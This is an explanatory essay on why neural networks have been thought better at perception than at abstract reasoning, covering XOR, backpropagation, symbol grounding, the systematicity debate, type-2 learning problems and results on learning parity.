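# Why neural networks have been thought better at perception than at abstract reasoning

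## Neural networks and the terms of the question

An artificial neural network is a computing system made of many simple units that pass numbers to one another along weighted connections. A training procedure adjusts the weights, example by example, until the outputs are correct, so nobody writes the network's rules by hand. Psychologists and philosophers of the 1980s called such systems connectionist networks. From that decade on, many researchers held that these networks suit perception, such as recognising a face or a spoken word, but not abstract reasoning. Their argument rests on a few technical ideas, most of which can be explained using an example with two inputs and four cases.

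### How a network computes and learns

Each unit multiplies every incoming number by the weight of the connection it arrived on, adds up the results, and applies a fixed function to the total to get its output. In the oldest designs that function was a threshold, so the unit output 1 if the total exceeded a set value and 0 otherwise. Units are arranged in layers. Input units hold the data (the brightness of each pixel, say), output units hold the answer, and any layer in between is called hidden. *Deep Feedforward Networks*, a chapter of Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville's textbook *Deep Learning*, explains that these layers are called hidden because the training examples specify what the last layer should produce but not what the layers before it should do. Since all the units compute much the same simple function, what a network can do depends mostly on its weights.

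Training starts from random weights and a set of inputs with their correct answers. A typical system in 2015 might have had hundreds of millions of weights, according to a review by LeCun, Bengio and Hinton in *Nature* that year. The training program measures the error, for instance the squared difference between actual and correct outputs, and works out for each weight whether the error would rise or fall if that weight grew slightly. Then it moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats. This method is called gradient descent, and can be pictured as walking downhill on a landscape where each point is a setting of the weights and the height is the error.

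Hidden units make this harder, because nobody has a correct value to compare them with. Several groups found the way round this independently in the 1970s and 1980s. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1985), in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, set out the version that caught on, now known as backpropagation. It takes two passes through the network. The forward pass computes every unit's output, layer by layer. The backward pass gives every unit an error signal, δ. For an output unit,

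δ = (t − o) · f′(net),

where t is the correct output, o the actual one, and f′(net) the slope of the unit's function at its current total. A hidden unit j gets its signal from the units it feeds:

δⱼ = f′(netⱼ) · Σₖ δₖwₖⱼ.

A hidden unit with strong connections to units that had large errors tends to get a large signal. The weight from unit i to unit j then changes by η · δⱼ · oᵢ, where η is a small constant that sets the step size. A hard threshold will not work because its slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it is infinite. Rumelhart and colleagues mostly used the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−net), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1.

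Walking downhill can end in a local minimum, a hollow that is not the lowest point. This was long the standard worry about the method, and it was one reason most machine-learning researchers ignored neural networks in the late 1990s. The worry turned out to be largely misplaced. Rumelhart and colleagues had encountered very few bad minima in hundreds of small simulations, and LeCun and colleagues report that large networks nearly always reach solutions of similar quality wherever they start.

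The goal of training is generalisation, which means giving correct answers on cases that were not in the training examples. A low error on the training examples is not enough, because a network with enough weights could store the answers. To measure generalisation, people hold back some examples, called the test set, and score the trained network on those.

### The exclusive-or problem

Exclusive-or, or XOR, takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and gives 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Suppose a single threshold unit tries to compute it, with weights w₁ and w₂ and threshold θ. *Training Hidden Units with Back Propagation*, a teaching chapter on these networks, lists what each of the four cases demands:

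| Inputs | Correct output | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 < θ |
| 0, 1 | 1 | w₂ > θ |
| 1, 0 | 1 | w₁ > θ |
| 1, 1 | 0 | w₁ + w₂ < θ |

No weights meet all four. Adding the two middle rows gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. The top row makes θ positive, so 2θ is larger than θ, and the sum of the weights must therefore exceed θ, which the bottom row forbids. (The top row is easy to overlook, but the proof needs it. With θ = −1 and both weights at −0.9, the other three rows hold.)

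The algebra can also be shown as a picture, with the four cases at the corners of a square. A weighted sum with a threshold corresponds to a straight line across the square, with the 1s on one side and the 0s on the other. XOR has its 1s at opposite corners, and no straight line can separate those two corners from the other two. Without the threshold, the weighted sum plus a constant that comes closest to the right answers gives 0.5 in all four cases, so it doesn't distinguish the 1s from the 0s.

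Rumelhart and colleagues trace the failure to a general property of networks without hidden units. These networks give similar outputs to similar inputs, and the outside world determines which inputs count as similar. This property is often useful because it lets a network respond sensibly to new patterns. In XOR, though, the inputs that differ most (0,0 and 1,1, or 0,1 and 1,0) need the same output, and inputs one digit apart need different outputs.

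We can now add two hidden units, A and B, which each receive both inputs with weights of 1. A has a threshold of 0.5, so it comes on if at least one input is on. B has a threshold of 1.5, so it comes on only if both are. The output unit has a threshold of 0.5, with a weight of +1 from A and −1 from B.

| Inputs | A | B | A − B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
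| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The output unit is a weighted sum with a threshold, like the device that failed before, but it succeeds because it adds up different numbers. The inputs 0,1 and 1,0, which sat at opposite corners, both become A = 1, B = 0, and a straight line can separate that point from the other two. The same scheme extends to parity, the task of deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones.

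A representation is the way information about an input is coded at some stage of processing. The pair 0,1 is one representation of the second case, and the pair 1,0 on the hidden units is another. Re-representation, or recoding, means turning one coding into another that makes the wanted answer easier to read off. Recoding usually discards information. Here, A and B alone don't show which of the two inputs was on, but XOR doesn't depend on that. The hidden units also need a threshold or some other nonlinear function, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is only another weighted sum, and the hidden units would otherwise add nothing.

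Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, whose 1969 book *Perceptrons* made the limits of single-layer networks famous, already knew that a network with enough hidden units can recode its inputs to support any mapping from inputs to outputs. They lacked a way to find the weights, which backpropagation later supplied. Rumelhart and colleagues trained networks on XOR hundreds of times, and the training got stuck twice. One successful run took 558 sweeps through the four cases and reached a solution rather different from the one above. It used a single hidden unit that came on when neither input was on, along with direct connections from input to output.

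All of these networks were trained on all four XOR cases, however, so there was no new case to test them on. Their success shows that a network can learn a recoding, but not that it has learned a rule rather than stored four answers.

*Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) reports a slightly larger experiment that did test new cases. Its network learned two family trees of identical shape, one English and one Italian, with 24 people in all. Each fact was a triple, such as Victoria, husband, James, and the network had to supply the third term from the first two. After training on 100 of the 104 possible facts, it got the remaining four right. The input had a separate unit for each person and so carried no information about who was related to whom. Yet after training, one unit in the first hidden layer distinguished English people from Italian,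 another encoded the person's generation, and another the branch of the family. English people ended up with nearly the same code as their Italian counterparts, so what the network learned from one tree carried over to the other. Four facts are a very small test, and the network could not accept a 25th person as input. Still, it had recoded its input to perform a task that looks more like reasoning than like seeing.

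### Perception, abstraction and the ground between

Low-level perception here means extracting features from sensory input and assigning the input to categories. The standard example is recognizing a handwritten digit, where the input is a grid of pixel brightnesses and the output is one of ten labels. Pixels and sound samples are direct sensory input, meaning raw measurements rather than features or symbols that a person has prepared.

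The task already requires a good deal of recoding. LeCun and colleagues give the example of the Samoyed, a white dog that looks much like a wolf. Two photographs of Samoyeds in different poses may have little in common pixel by pixel, while a Samoyed and a wolf in the same pose against similar backgrounds may match closely. A weighted sum of raw pixels cannot group the two Samoyeds together and exclude the wolf. This is the same problem as XOR, and a network with many layers solves it in the same way, by recoding pixels as edges, edges as small motifs, and motifs as parts of objects.

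High-level abstraction means finding and using relations or rules that hold regardless of the particular items involved. One example is judging that two unfamiliar shapes are the same. Neither shape has a category yet, so the judgement depends on the relation between them, and a person who can make it for two squiggles can also make it for two inkblots.

A network can handle a narrow version of this. In the same 1986 paper, Rumelhart and colleagues trained one to detect whether a row of six bits was symmetrical, with the right half mirroring the left. No single bit is evidence either way. The network solved the problem with two hidden units, in which the weights on mirror-image positions were equal in size and opposite in sign, so that matching bits cancelled out. The weights on each side were in the ratio 1:2:4, which gave every possible half-row a different total, so only a symmetrical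 row cancelled completely. This solution works only for those six positions, because a row of eight would add connections with no trained weights. Training also covered all 64 possible rows, which left no new ones to test the network on. Whether a network can learn sameness in general, for items and positions it wasn't trained on, is a much harder question.

Many visual tasks fall between the two definitions. Counting the dots in a picture starts from pixels, as naming a digit does, but no single patch of the picture shows the number. The viewer has to pick out each dot and count it once, and the same procedure must also work for other objects, such as cows. Following one line through a tangle takes a chain of small steps, each starting where the previous one stopped. Both tasks require extracting features from a scene and relating its parts to each other. A wrong answer on either task can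 come from doing either of these poorly, and the cause can't be determined from the score alone.

Some researchers would reject the distinction between perception and abstract reasoning. Chalmers, French and Hofstadter (1992), in *High-level perception, representation, and analogy*, argued that perceptual processes cannot be separated from the rest of cognition even in principle. They were criticizing the practice, common in artificial intelligence at the time, of giving a program hand-coded representations as though another module would eventually produce them. If they are right, we should not expect to find separate faculties for seeing and thinking. Tasks could still differ in how hard they are for a network to learn, which is the claim at issue here.

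### Symbolic AI and present-day models

The programs that Chalmers and colleagues were criticising belong to symbolic AI, which represents information as strings of symbols and processes them by explicit rules. A rule such as "if X is a parent of Y and Y is a parent of Z, then X is a grandparent of Z" applies to any names, including ones the program has never processed. Symbolic programs therefore have abstraction in the sense above built in, but they have difficulty turning pixels into symbols. Networks are reputed to have the opposite strengths and weaknesses. They cope well with noisy input and fuzzy categories, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* explains, but many defenders of the symbolic view doubt that they are good at the rule-based processing that, on that view, underlies language and reasoning. The two approaches are not mutually exclusive, and some connectionists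 hold that the brain is a network that implements a symbol processor.

Four newer terms recur in the later evidence. A transformer is a network design, introduced by Google researchers in 2017, in which each position in a sequence takes in a weighted mix of information from other positions. The network computes these mixing weights afresh for every input, whereas the weights in the XOR network stay fixed once training ends. A language model is a network, now usually a transformer, trained to predict the next word or word fragment in very large amounts of text, and often trained further to follow instructions and solve problems. A multimodal model is a language model that also takes images or other sensory data as input. Typically, another network first turns the image into a series of vectors, which the model processes alongside words. Chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps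 that a language model writes before its answer. Each step becomes part of the input for the next, so the model is no longer limited to the recodings that fit into one pass through its layers.

### What is in dispute

If there is a division between what neural networks learn well and what they learn badly, it has traditionally been drawn between perception and abstraction. XOR suggests that it may instead lie between problems in which similar inputs call for similar answers and problems in which they don't. These two divisions are different, since telling a Samoyed from a wolf is clearly a problem of perception, yet similar inputs call for different answers.

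With enough hidden units, the right recoding exists, so a network's failure must have another cause. Gradient descent might not find the recoding. The training examples might fit several rules equally well, and the network might learn one that people did not intend. Or the input might reach the network in a form that has already lost what the task requires. The remedy depends on the cause. Better examples could help a network that has learned the wrong rule, but more practice at reasoning will not restore a detail that was lost when the picture was converted into a series of vectors.

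## The argument as it was first made

No single paper contains the whole argument that networks suit perception and not abstract reasoning. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists supplied the parts between 1988 and 1992, usually in the course of a dispute about something else, such as how the mind works or where words get their meanings. Put together, the parts run like this:

1. Sensory input carries many statistical cues to whatever produced it, most of them weak.
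2. A network with hidden layers can learn from examples to recode those cues into categories.
3. Abstract tasks turn on relations between items, and surface cues do not show those relations.
4. Any set of examples fits many different relations, so the examples alone do not single out the right one.
5. Therefore networks that learn from examples suit perception and do not suit abstract reasoning.

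Weak cues can be enough if there are many of them. If a program has to tell cats from dogs using 25 independent cues, each right 60 percent of the time, a majority vote among them is right about 85 percent of the time. With 101 cues, it is right about 98 percent of the time. A majority vote is a weighted sum with a threshold, so a single unit can compute it. If the independent cues are each right only half the time, though, adding more does not improve the vote. Each input in XOR, taken alone, is also right only half the time, since it matches the correct output in two of the four cases. The philosopher Andy Clark and the computer scientist Chris Thornton later called such tasks type-2 problems, because their regularities appear only after the input is recoded, and used "type-1" for problems whose regularities appear in the frequencies of the raw input.

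The conclusion doesn't follow from these premises alone. Photographs also fit many different categories. If the only animals with red collars in a training set happen to be cats, the set fits "cat" and "cat, or anything in a red collar" equally well. Networks can still learn to recognise cats because of inductive bias, meaning whatever makes a learner prefer some generalisations over others that fit the same examples. So the argument needs a further claim, that a network's biases suit sensory categories but not relations. It also assumes that the network learns only from examples, with no helpful structure built in and no way to follow instructions. Most of the disagreement was about these unstated assumptions.

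### Networks as the link between senses and symbols

The plainest division of labour came from Harnad (1990), a psychologist who was chiefly worried about symbolic AI. *The Symbol Grounding Problem* points out that a symbolic program manipulates tokens by rules that depend only on the tokens' shapes, so any meaning comes from the people who read them. Harnad compared this to trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads only to more characters. He thought the task would be just as impossible with the whole of Chinese literature available. The symbol grounding problem is how symbols could get their meaning from something other than more symbols.

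Harnad's solution builds up from icons, which are analog copies of what reaches the sense organs, such as the shape a horse casts on the retina. A system can compare two icons to judge whether two things look the same and how alike they are, but it can't identify them this way, because horse icons vary endlessly and shade into those of mules and donkeys. To identify a horse, the system needs features that reliably separate horses from whatever it might confuse them with. Harnad proposed that a connectionist network learns those features. The network receives icons, gets feedback on the correct names, and adjusts its weights until it no longer confuses the things in its sample. The features it learns are provisional, since a new look-alike may require new ones.

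The names can then be used as symbols and combined by rule. A system that has learned to pick out horses and stripes by sight can define a zebra as a horse with stripes, and Harnad argued that it could in principle recognise a zebra the first time it saw one. A network that has only learned to attach the names "horse" and "stripes" cannot do this, because it has no rules for combining them.

One detail of the scheme sits awkwardly with the usual division. Harnad treats the judgement that two things are the same as a basic sensory operation, done by laying one icon over the other. That works for shapes nobody has seen before, which makes it look like an abstract ability. But Harnad's system has the comparison built in, whereas a network that must learn to compare from examples gets no such help. Laying icons over one another also fails when the likeness is itself a relation. The pairs AA and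 BB have no shape in common, yet both are pairs of identical things. (The psychologist Gary Marcus later tried networks on an identity task in the same spirit.)

Harnad was cautious about how much of this anyone knew. Symbolic AI seemed better at formal and language-like tasks and networks at sensory, motor and learning tasks, but the two overlapped a good deal, and neither had gone much beyond toy problems. Harnad insisted that sensory categories must have invariant features, arguing that people could not otherwise identify things as they do. This inference from human ability leaves open whether a network could find the features. Harnad wrote that the power of connectionist learning remained to be tested, and later trained small networks on category learning. In 1990, the claim that networks suit perception was still partly unproven.

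### Memory, crowded scenes and faint regularities

Marvin Minsky attributed neural networks' difficulty with abstraction to a lack of short-term memory. By 1991 he considered networks promising at pattern recognition, clustering, optimisation and retrieving knowledge, but far weaker at parsing, causal analysis and reasoning towards a goal. To understand "the dog that the cat chased ran away", a system has to remember "the dog" while it processes the clause about the cat, then return to it. A uniform network must use the same units for both clauses, so the inner clause either garbles or erases the outer one. Search also requires short-term memory, because a system that explores one line of play in a game must return to the starting position without forgetting what it found. Even comparing two patterns requires remembering one while examining the other.

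This diagnosis doesn't neatly separate seeing from thinking. Minsky observed that a network can often recognise an isolated object by adding up the evidence from its features, but may miss the same object in a crowded scene, where it must first work out which features belong to which object. A red square beside a green circle has the same colours and shapes as a green square beside a red circle. A device that only tallies features can't distinguish the two scenes, although doing so isn't high-level reasoning.

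Minsky was also criticising particular designs, those with very little internal organisation. He proposed adding memory and specialised parts, and combining networks with symbolic methods. He judged purely symbolic programs to be no better, because they handled approximation and analogy badly. Much of his criticism would not apply to a network with a working short-term memory, so it is a poor basis for any claim about neural networks in general.

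The cognitive scientist David Kirsh raised a difficulty about learning that would remain even in a well-organised network, which is that the regularity to be learned may be barely present in the input. In 100 examples, for instance, a cue with no connection to the answer will usually agree with it between 40 and 60 times by luck. A genuine cue that is right 52 percent of the time starts to stand out only after a few thousand examples. If the learner also has thousands of useless cues to choose from, some of them will look better than the genuine one for much longer. More data eventually helps, but not if the learner looks only at single cues and the right cue is a combination, as in XOR.

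### Systematicity

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn based an objection to neural networks on the claim that human abilities come in clusters. They argued that anyone who understands "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John". They called this property systematicity, meaning that someone who can think or process one combination of parts can also handle related combinations. Someone who had memorised an enormous phrase book would lack it, because a person can learn any page without learning the others.

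Fodor and Pylyshyn's explanation was that the thoughts "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John" are made of the same parts, as the two sentences are. A mind that builds thoughts from the parts "John", "loves" and "the girl" by general rules will be able to build both. In a connectionist network as Fodor and Pylyshyn understood it, a thought corresponds to a node, or to a set of active nodes, with causal connections to other nodes. The label "John loves the girl" beside a node is only for human readers and plays no part in the processing. A network could therefore have a node for one thought and none for the other. They concluded that the mind is not a connectionist network, except perhaps at the lower level where neurons implement a symbol system.

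Fodor and Pylyshyn made the same argument about inference. People can infer that John went to the store from "John and Mary and Susan went to the store", and equally well from "John and Mary went to the store". A symbolic program draws both conclusions by the same operation, which detaches a part from the whole. A network might handle premises with one, three or five names and fail on those with two, four or six. Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network could be wired to handle every case, since networks can realise virtually any mapping from inputs to outputs. But they objected that nothing about networks ensures that one with some of these abilities has the others, so a connectionist would have to explain why minds with such gaps are never found.

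The argument applies to perception as well as reasoning, although many people have taken it to show that networks can perceive but can't reason. Fodor and Pylyshyn extended systematicity to animals and to perception, and bet that no one would find a creature that could learn to choose the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle but could not learn to choose the one in which the triangle is larger. If they were right about networks, seeing which of two shapes is larger would be as much of a problem for a network as understanding a sentence about love. They distinguished processes that depend on how parts are arranged from processes that don't, and much of vision is of the first kind.

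Fodor and Pylyshyn ended by offering connectionists four options, one of which came close to naming a kind of mental process that suited networks. Networks might account for the processes that amount to statistical inference, though Fodor and Pylyshyn doubted that these made up much of the mind. Their example was a network that Rumelhart and McClelland built in 1986 to turn English verbs into the past tense. As Fodor and Pylyshyn described it, the network computed the correlation between the sound of a verb's ending and the form of its past tense, then gave each new verb the form that had most often gone with that sound.

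### The connectionist reply

Connectionists had by then received a conciliatory proposal that networks handle early vision and other low-level processes, and symbolic programs handle the rest. Smolensky (1988) rejected it in *On the proper treatment of connectionism* and instead separated conscious rule-following from intuition. A beginner working through a physics problem with the textbook open is consciously following rules. What Smolensky called the intuitive processor handles perception, practised movement and fluent speech, and also the intuitions of an expert physicist or game player. This division therefore assigns a large share of abstract thought to networks.

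The past-tense network shows what this might look like. Children often say "went" correctly, then start saying "goed", then recover. A symbolic explanation is that the child has acquired the rule "add -ed" and applies it too widely. Smolensky's account doesn't require a rule. A young child knows few verbs, most of them irregular, and the connections that produce "went" work well enough for that small set. Then the child learns many regular verbs, which strengthen connections that push every verb towards -ed. The child returns to "went" when new connections become strong enough to cancel the ending. Fodor and Pylyshyn thought the critics of this model had a much stronger case, both on the record of children's errors and on what adults can do.

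Smolensky also sketched how a network could consciously follow rules. In his account, the network has learned a language well enough to store a sentence as a pattern of activity and to restore the whole pattern from a part of it. It is then taught rules of the form "if this holds, do that". When the condition holds, the matching part of a stored pattern brings back the rest, including the action, and the network carries it out. It recalls one rule at a time, so it works step by step. As it practices, ordinary learning builds direct connections from input to output, until the network produces the answer before it can recall the first rule. Smolensky imagined such a system writing a mathematical proof, using intuition to propose the steps and rules to check them.

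If this works, a network can take a relation from an instruction, which removes the original argument's assumption that it must extract every relation from examples. Chain of thought in today's language models is similar in that a step put into words guides the next one. Smolensky acknowledged in 1988 that nobody could yet build such a network, and called it "far from clear" whether networks had the computational power for high-level tasks. He also thought it very likely that they would contribute at least as much as symbolic models to explaining how people perform such tasks, but that a serious test of the approach was at least a decade away.

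Smolensky answered that the systematicity argument applies only to networks in which one unit stands for one concept. In the networks he meant, a concept is a pattern over many units, and patterns can have parts. At a meeting in 1984, Pylyshyn himself had suggested subtracting the pattern for a cup without coffee from the pattern for a cup with coffee. The remainder includes features such as hot liquid, burnt odour and brown liquid touching porcelain, so it represents coffee as found in a cup. Subtracting "can without coffee" from "can with coffee" would leave a slightly different pattern. Smolensky held that these versions resemble one another closely enough to function almost like a single reusable symbol.

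Fodor and Pylyshyn had an answer to that too. Turtles are slower than rabbits, and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, so turtles are slower than Ferraris. The inference is valid because "slower than" means the same thing each time. If its meaning shifts a little with context, as the meaning of "coffee" does in Smolensky's example, the conclusion is no longer guaranteed. Calling the meanings similar doesn't solve the problem without a definition of similarity that ensures true premises lead to a true conclusion, and Fodor and Pylyshyn knew of no such definition.

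This seems to be the central disagreement, and it is partly about what needs explaining. Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted to explain why valid inference is possible at all, while Smolensky wanted to explain why people mostly reason correctly but sometimes slip. Reusable parts that are only approximately the same from one use to the next would produce that sort of behaviour. The two accounts make different predictions about errors. With exact symbols, putting a familiar item in an unusual context should make no difference. With approximate parts, errors should become more common as the context becomes more unusual, or as small discrepancies build up over a long chain of inferences.

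Two further replies appeared in 1990. In *What connectionist models learn* (1990), Hanson and Burr argued that networks are distinctive because they let researchers study how learning and representation affect each other, not because they use distributed patterns or lack explicit rules. They maintained that layers of simple units, with a rule for updating the connections, are enough to build models of reasoning as well as of perception and memory. The link between learning and representation bears on systematicity because Fodor and Pylyshyn judged what a network can represent from its design. If training shapes the representations, researchers have to train the network and examine the representations it forms.

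Training gave the family-tree network of 1986 shared codes for related people, so its representations became more than simple labels. But it had one set of units for the person in the question and another for the person in the answer, so nothing it learned about Victoria in the first role carried over automatically to Victoria in the second. Fodor and Pylyshyn objected to exactly this arrangement, in which "John as lover" and "John as loved" are no more related to each other than either is to "has a handle".

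Nick Chater and Mike Oaksford's reply, also from 1990, challenged the suggestion that networks might merely implement a symbol system. Fodor and Pylyshyn treated implementation as something psychologists can set aside. Chater and Oaksford denied that psychology is so independent of implementation, because the machinery affects which mental processes are practicable. This means that calling networks an implementation doesn't make them irrelevant to psychology, though it doesn't show that networks can be systematic.

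### Who did the recoding?

Chalmers, French and Hofstadter criticized two well-known symbolic programs for relying on hand-coded representations. BACON modeled scientific discovery, and the Structure-Mapping Engine found analogies between descriptions. BACON could rediscover Kepler's law relating a planet's distance from the sun to the length of its year, but it started with a neat table of those two quantities. Much of Kepler's achievement lay in picking out the quantities that mattered. The three objected that such programs skip the part of thinking in which a person decides how to see the situation, and that the right way to see it depends on the problem.

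Many analogy researchers were unpersuaded. They thought it useful to divide the process into stages, such as retrieving a remembered case, matching it to the new one and identifying what they have in common, and to study one stage at a time. This is a reasonable way to do research, and it becomes a problem only when someone compares a program that was given the relevant relations with a network that had to find them.

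The same criticism applied to networks of the period. Smolensky acknowledged that connectionists generally borrowed their input features from existing theories and adapted them in somewhat ad hoc ways. The past-tense network, for example, received the sounds of verbs as features drawn from linguistics, such as "roundedness preceded by frontalness and followed by backness". Smolensky added that the choice of code largely determines how a model generalises, because a network treats inputs with similar codes alike. The designer's choice of code may therefore partly explain why a network of that era succeeded at an abstract task, or may explain why it failed. Whether surface cues show a relation also depends on how the task is coded as well as on the task itself.

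### Three explanations of the same failure

The writers above mostly agreed that the networks of their day were weak at abstract tasks, but they explained this in three quite different ways. Later writers have often treated these explanations as one.

One explanation is that the relation is too hard to find. The network could compute it if somebody set the weights correctly, but training on the available examples doesn't produce those weights. Kirsh's question and the premise that examples fit many relations both belong to this explanation. If it is right, the same network should succeed when it gets more examples, or when someone recodes the input to make the relation easier to see. Continued failure after both would count against it. It would also be weaker as a general account of networks if they regularly found well-hidden relations without such help and applied them to new cases.

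Another explanation, proposed by Fodor and Pylyshyn and mostly accepted by Harnad, is that networks lack structured representations. Evidence against it would be an ordinary network, with no symbolic machinery built in, that learns from sentences in which the girl is always the one loved and can then handle sentences in which she loves someone else. One such result would prove little, since Fodor and Pylyshyn allowed that a network might happen to handle both kinds of sentence. The result would have to recur across many training runs, with different starting weights and different sentences. Even then, they could reply that training had produced a symbol system inside the network. That reply would protect their theory of the mind, but it would concede that a network can learn to reason from examples.

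The remaining explanation is that the network reasoned poorly because it received symbols prepared by people, with no link to the senses. It would count against this explanation if a network learned from raw pixels to name objects reliably but still failed on relations between them, or if a system trained only on text reasoned well. The second finding would not refute Harnad's own thesis, which is about meaning. Harnad said that symbol grounding is a problem for models of the mind and not for AI in general, where useful performance may be all that anyone wants, though he suspected that grounding would improve performance, especially in robotics and machine vision.

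Suppose a network is trained to label pairs of letters "same" or "different", then fails on letters that were not in its training data. All three explanations fit this failure. To separate them, an experimenter could add many more training letters, give the network a built-in way to store one item while processing another, or replace the letters with photographs of objects. If each letter has its own input unit, as each person did in the family-tree network, a new letter uses connections that training never adjusted, and the codes for two different letters have nothing in common. Photographs share pixels and edges, so switching to them changes the code as well as connecting the network to the senses, and any improvement might have nothing to do with grounding. A fair comparison would include a third group of networks whose inputs are arbitrary strings of numbers that overlap as much as the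 photographs do but depict nothing.

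## Theory: which regularities can be learned from examples

A network that fails to tell "same" from "different" may simply have been unable to find the relation in its examples. Clark and Thornton (1997), in *Trading spaces*, tried to say what makes a regularity hard to find. They considered what could justify a learner in predicting a certain output when it has only a set of examples to go on, and they allowed three possibilities:

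1. P(y), how often the output y occurs overall. If 90 percent of the animals in the training set are cats, "cat" is a fair guess for the next one.
2. P(y | x), how often y occurs when some of the inputs have particular values. Most of the animals that purr may be cats, for instance.
3. P(y | g(x) = z), how often y occurs when some computation g, applied to the inputs, gives the result z.

A learner can estimate P(y) and P(y | x) by counting cases in the raw data, and these probabilities are enough to solve type-1 problems. Type-2 problems require P(y | g(x) = z), so the learner must first find a suitable function g of the input x.

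Clark and Thornton's demonstration has six examples, each with two numbers as input and a 0 or 1 as output. The learner doesn't receive the last column here, which gives the difference between the two numbers.

| First input | Second input | Output | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Half the outputs are 1, so P(y) doesn't help to predict them. The first input doesn't help either, because each of its values occurs once with an output of 1 and once with an output of 0. The second input helps slightly. When it is 2, the output is 1 in two cases out of three, and when it is 1, the output is 1 in one case out of three, so a learner that relied on it would get four of the six right. The difference between the two inputs predicts all six outputs, since the output is 1 when the difference is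 1 and 0 when the difference is 0 or 2.

Even with the right recoding, the table doesn't determine the rule. "The difference is 1" and "the difference is odd" both fit it, but they give different answers for the pair 4 and 1. The second rule is XOR applied to whether each number is odd, because a difference is odd exactly when one number is odd and the other is even.

Parity is the extreme case. With three bits, the strings that contain an odd number of ones are 001, 010, 100 and 111. If the first bit is 1, the possible strings are 100, 101, 110 and 111, and two of the four are odd. If the second bit is also known to be 0, only 100 and 101 remain, and one of them is odd. There are 18 ways to fix one or two of the three bits, and the probability of "odd" is 0.5 in every one. Fixing all three bits determines the answer, but each combination is a single string, so a learner that relies on these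 combinations has only memorised the table.

If one three-bit string is missing from the training set, counting how often each bit value occurs with each parity gives the wrong answer for that string. Without 111, for example, two of the three remaining strings that start with 1 are even, and the same is true for strings with 1 in the second or third position. Each single-bit frequency therefore favours "even" for 111, which has an odd number of 1s.

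### Finding the recoding

A learner can't try every g. There are 256 ways to turn three bits into a yes or no, and about 4.3 billion ways to do it with five. If g can be any computation, there are infinitely many candidates. Yet Clark and Thornton thought type-2 problems were common in ordinary life, from the behaviour of simple robots to learning a language, and animals and people solve them routinely. Evolution may have supplied some of the recodings, but Clark and Thornton looked for a more general explanation. They proposed that a learner makes as much use as it can of recodings it already has from simpler, type-1 learning. A learner that has already mastered subtraction can try it on the six examples and needs to search no further.

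Clark and Thornton saw this strategy in several different places. A teacher can present simple cases first, as Jeffrey Elman did when training a network on grammar. A system can consist of separate modules, so that what one module learns for one task can be used for another. In Annette Karmiloff-Smith's account of child development, children repeatedly recode what they already know, and a skill that began as a fixed routine becomes one they can take apart and use elsewhere. Clark and Thornton's boldest suggestion was that language and culture store recodings for everyone to use. Arabic numerals are an example. To find out whether the number of marks in a row of 137 tally marks is odd, you have to take account of every mark, but once someone has written the number as 137, you only need the last digit.

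The strategy works when the easy problems a learner has practised happen to contain parts of the hard ones. Practice at subtraction helps with the six examples, but practice at multiplication would help little.

Chater (1997) rejected the distinction outright in *What is the type-1/type-2 distinction?*, a commentary printed alongside the paper. Chater argued that it admits many functions that no computer can calculate, yet excludes trivial ones such as identity, which returns whatever number it receives. For example, a function might match its first input bit 99 percent of the time and follow no computable pattern the rest of the time, and a learner that counts frequencies would still do well on it. But if the training examples for identity run from 1 to 100 and the test is 101, the output 101 has never occurred, so no frequency supports it, however the learner recodes the input.

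Chater also argued that the two types appear to cover the same problems. A type-2 problem does become type-1 if somebody supplies the recoded input, as the last column of the table does. This seems decisive against treating the type as a property of the task alone. The objection is weaker if the type belongs to a task in a particular coding, and Clark and Thornton did define type-1 problems by the data "as originally coded". The identity example is harder to answer. Identity is one of the simplest rules that hold for any item, which is what abstraction means here, and an account based on frequencies cannot accommodate it.

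Gaskell (1997), in *Type-2 problems are difficult to learn, but generalize well (in general)*, kept the distinction but thought it had limited value in explaining generalisation and was more useful as a measure of how hard a regularity is to detect, since it is related to the size of the search. The six examples support this view, because a learner that has found the difference rule has an answer for 10 and 9, while one that relies on the frequencies of particular numbers has none.

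### What parity demands of a network

Minsky and Papert considered a machine with a layer of fixed detectors, each connected to some of the inputs, and one threshold unit that adds up the detectors' outputs with adjustable weights. They proved in 1969 that such a machine can compute parity only if at least one detector is connected to all the inputs.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose every detector ignores at least one bit, yet the weighted sum, less the threshold, is positive for every odd string and negative for every even one. Let the correct answer be +1 for odd strings and −1 for even ones. If we multiply each string's sum (less the threshold) by its correct answer, every result is positive, so the total over all strings is positive too. But for each detector, the strings fall into pairs that differ only in a bit it ignores. The detector gives the same output for both strings in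 a pair, while their correct answers are opposite, so its contributions to the total cancel. Everything therefore cancels and the total is zero, which is a contradiction.

A modern network easily avoids this limit because its hidden units usually receive all the inputs. In *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, Shoshani and Shamir (2025) give a construction in which 31 hidden units compute the parity of 30 bits exactly. It works because parity depends only on the number of ones. Any difficulty must therefore lie in learning the weights.

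Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, tested this with a slightly different problem. The correct answer was the parity of a random subset of the input bits, so the network had to learn which bits counted. The network had ten hidden units for every input bit, more than it needed. Learning got harder as the strings got longer, and at around 30 bits the network did no better than guessing after a reasonable amount of training.

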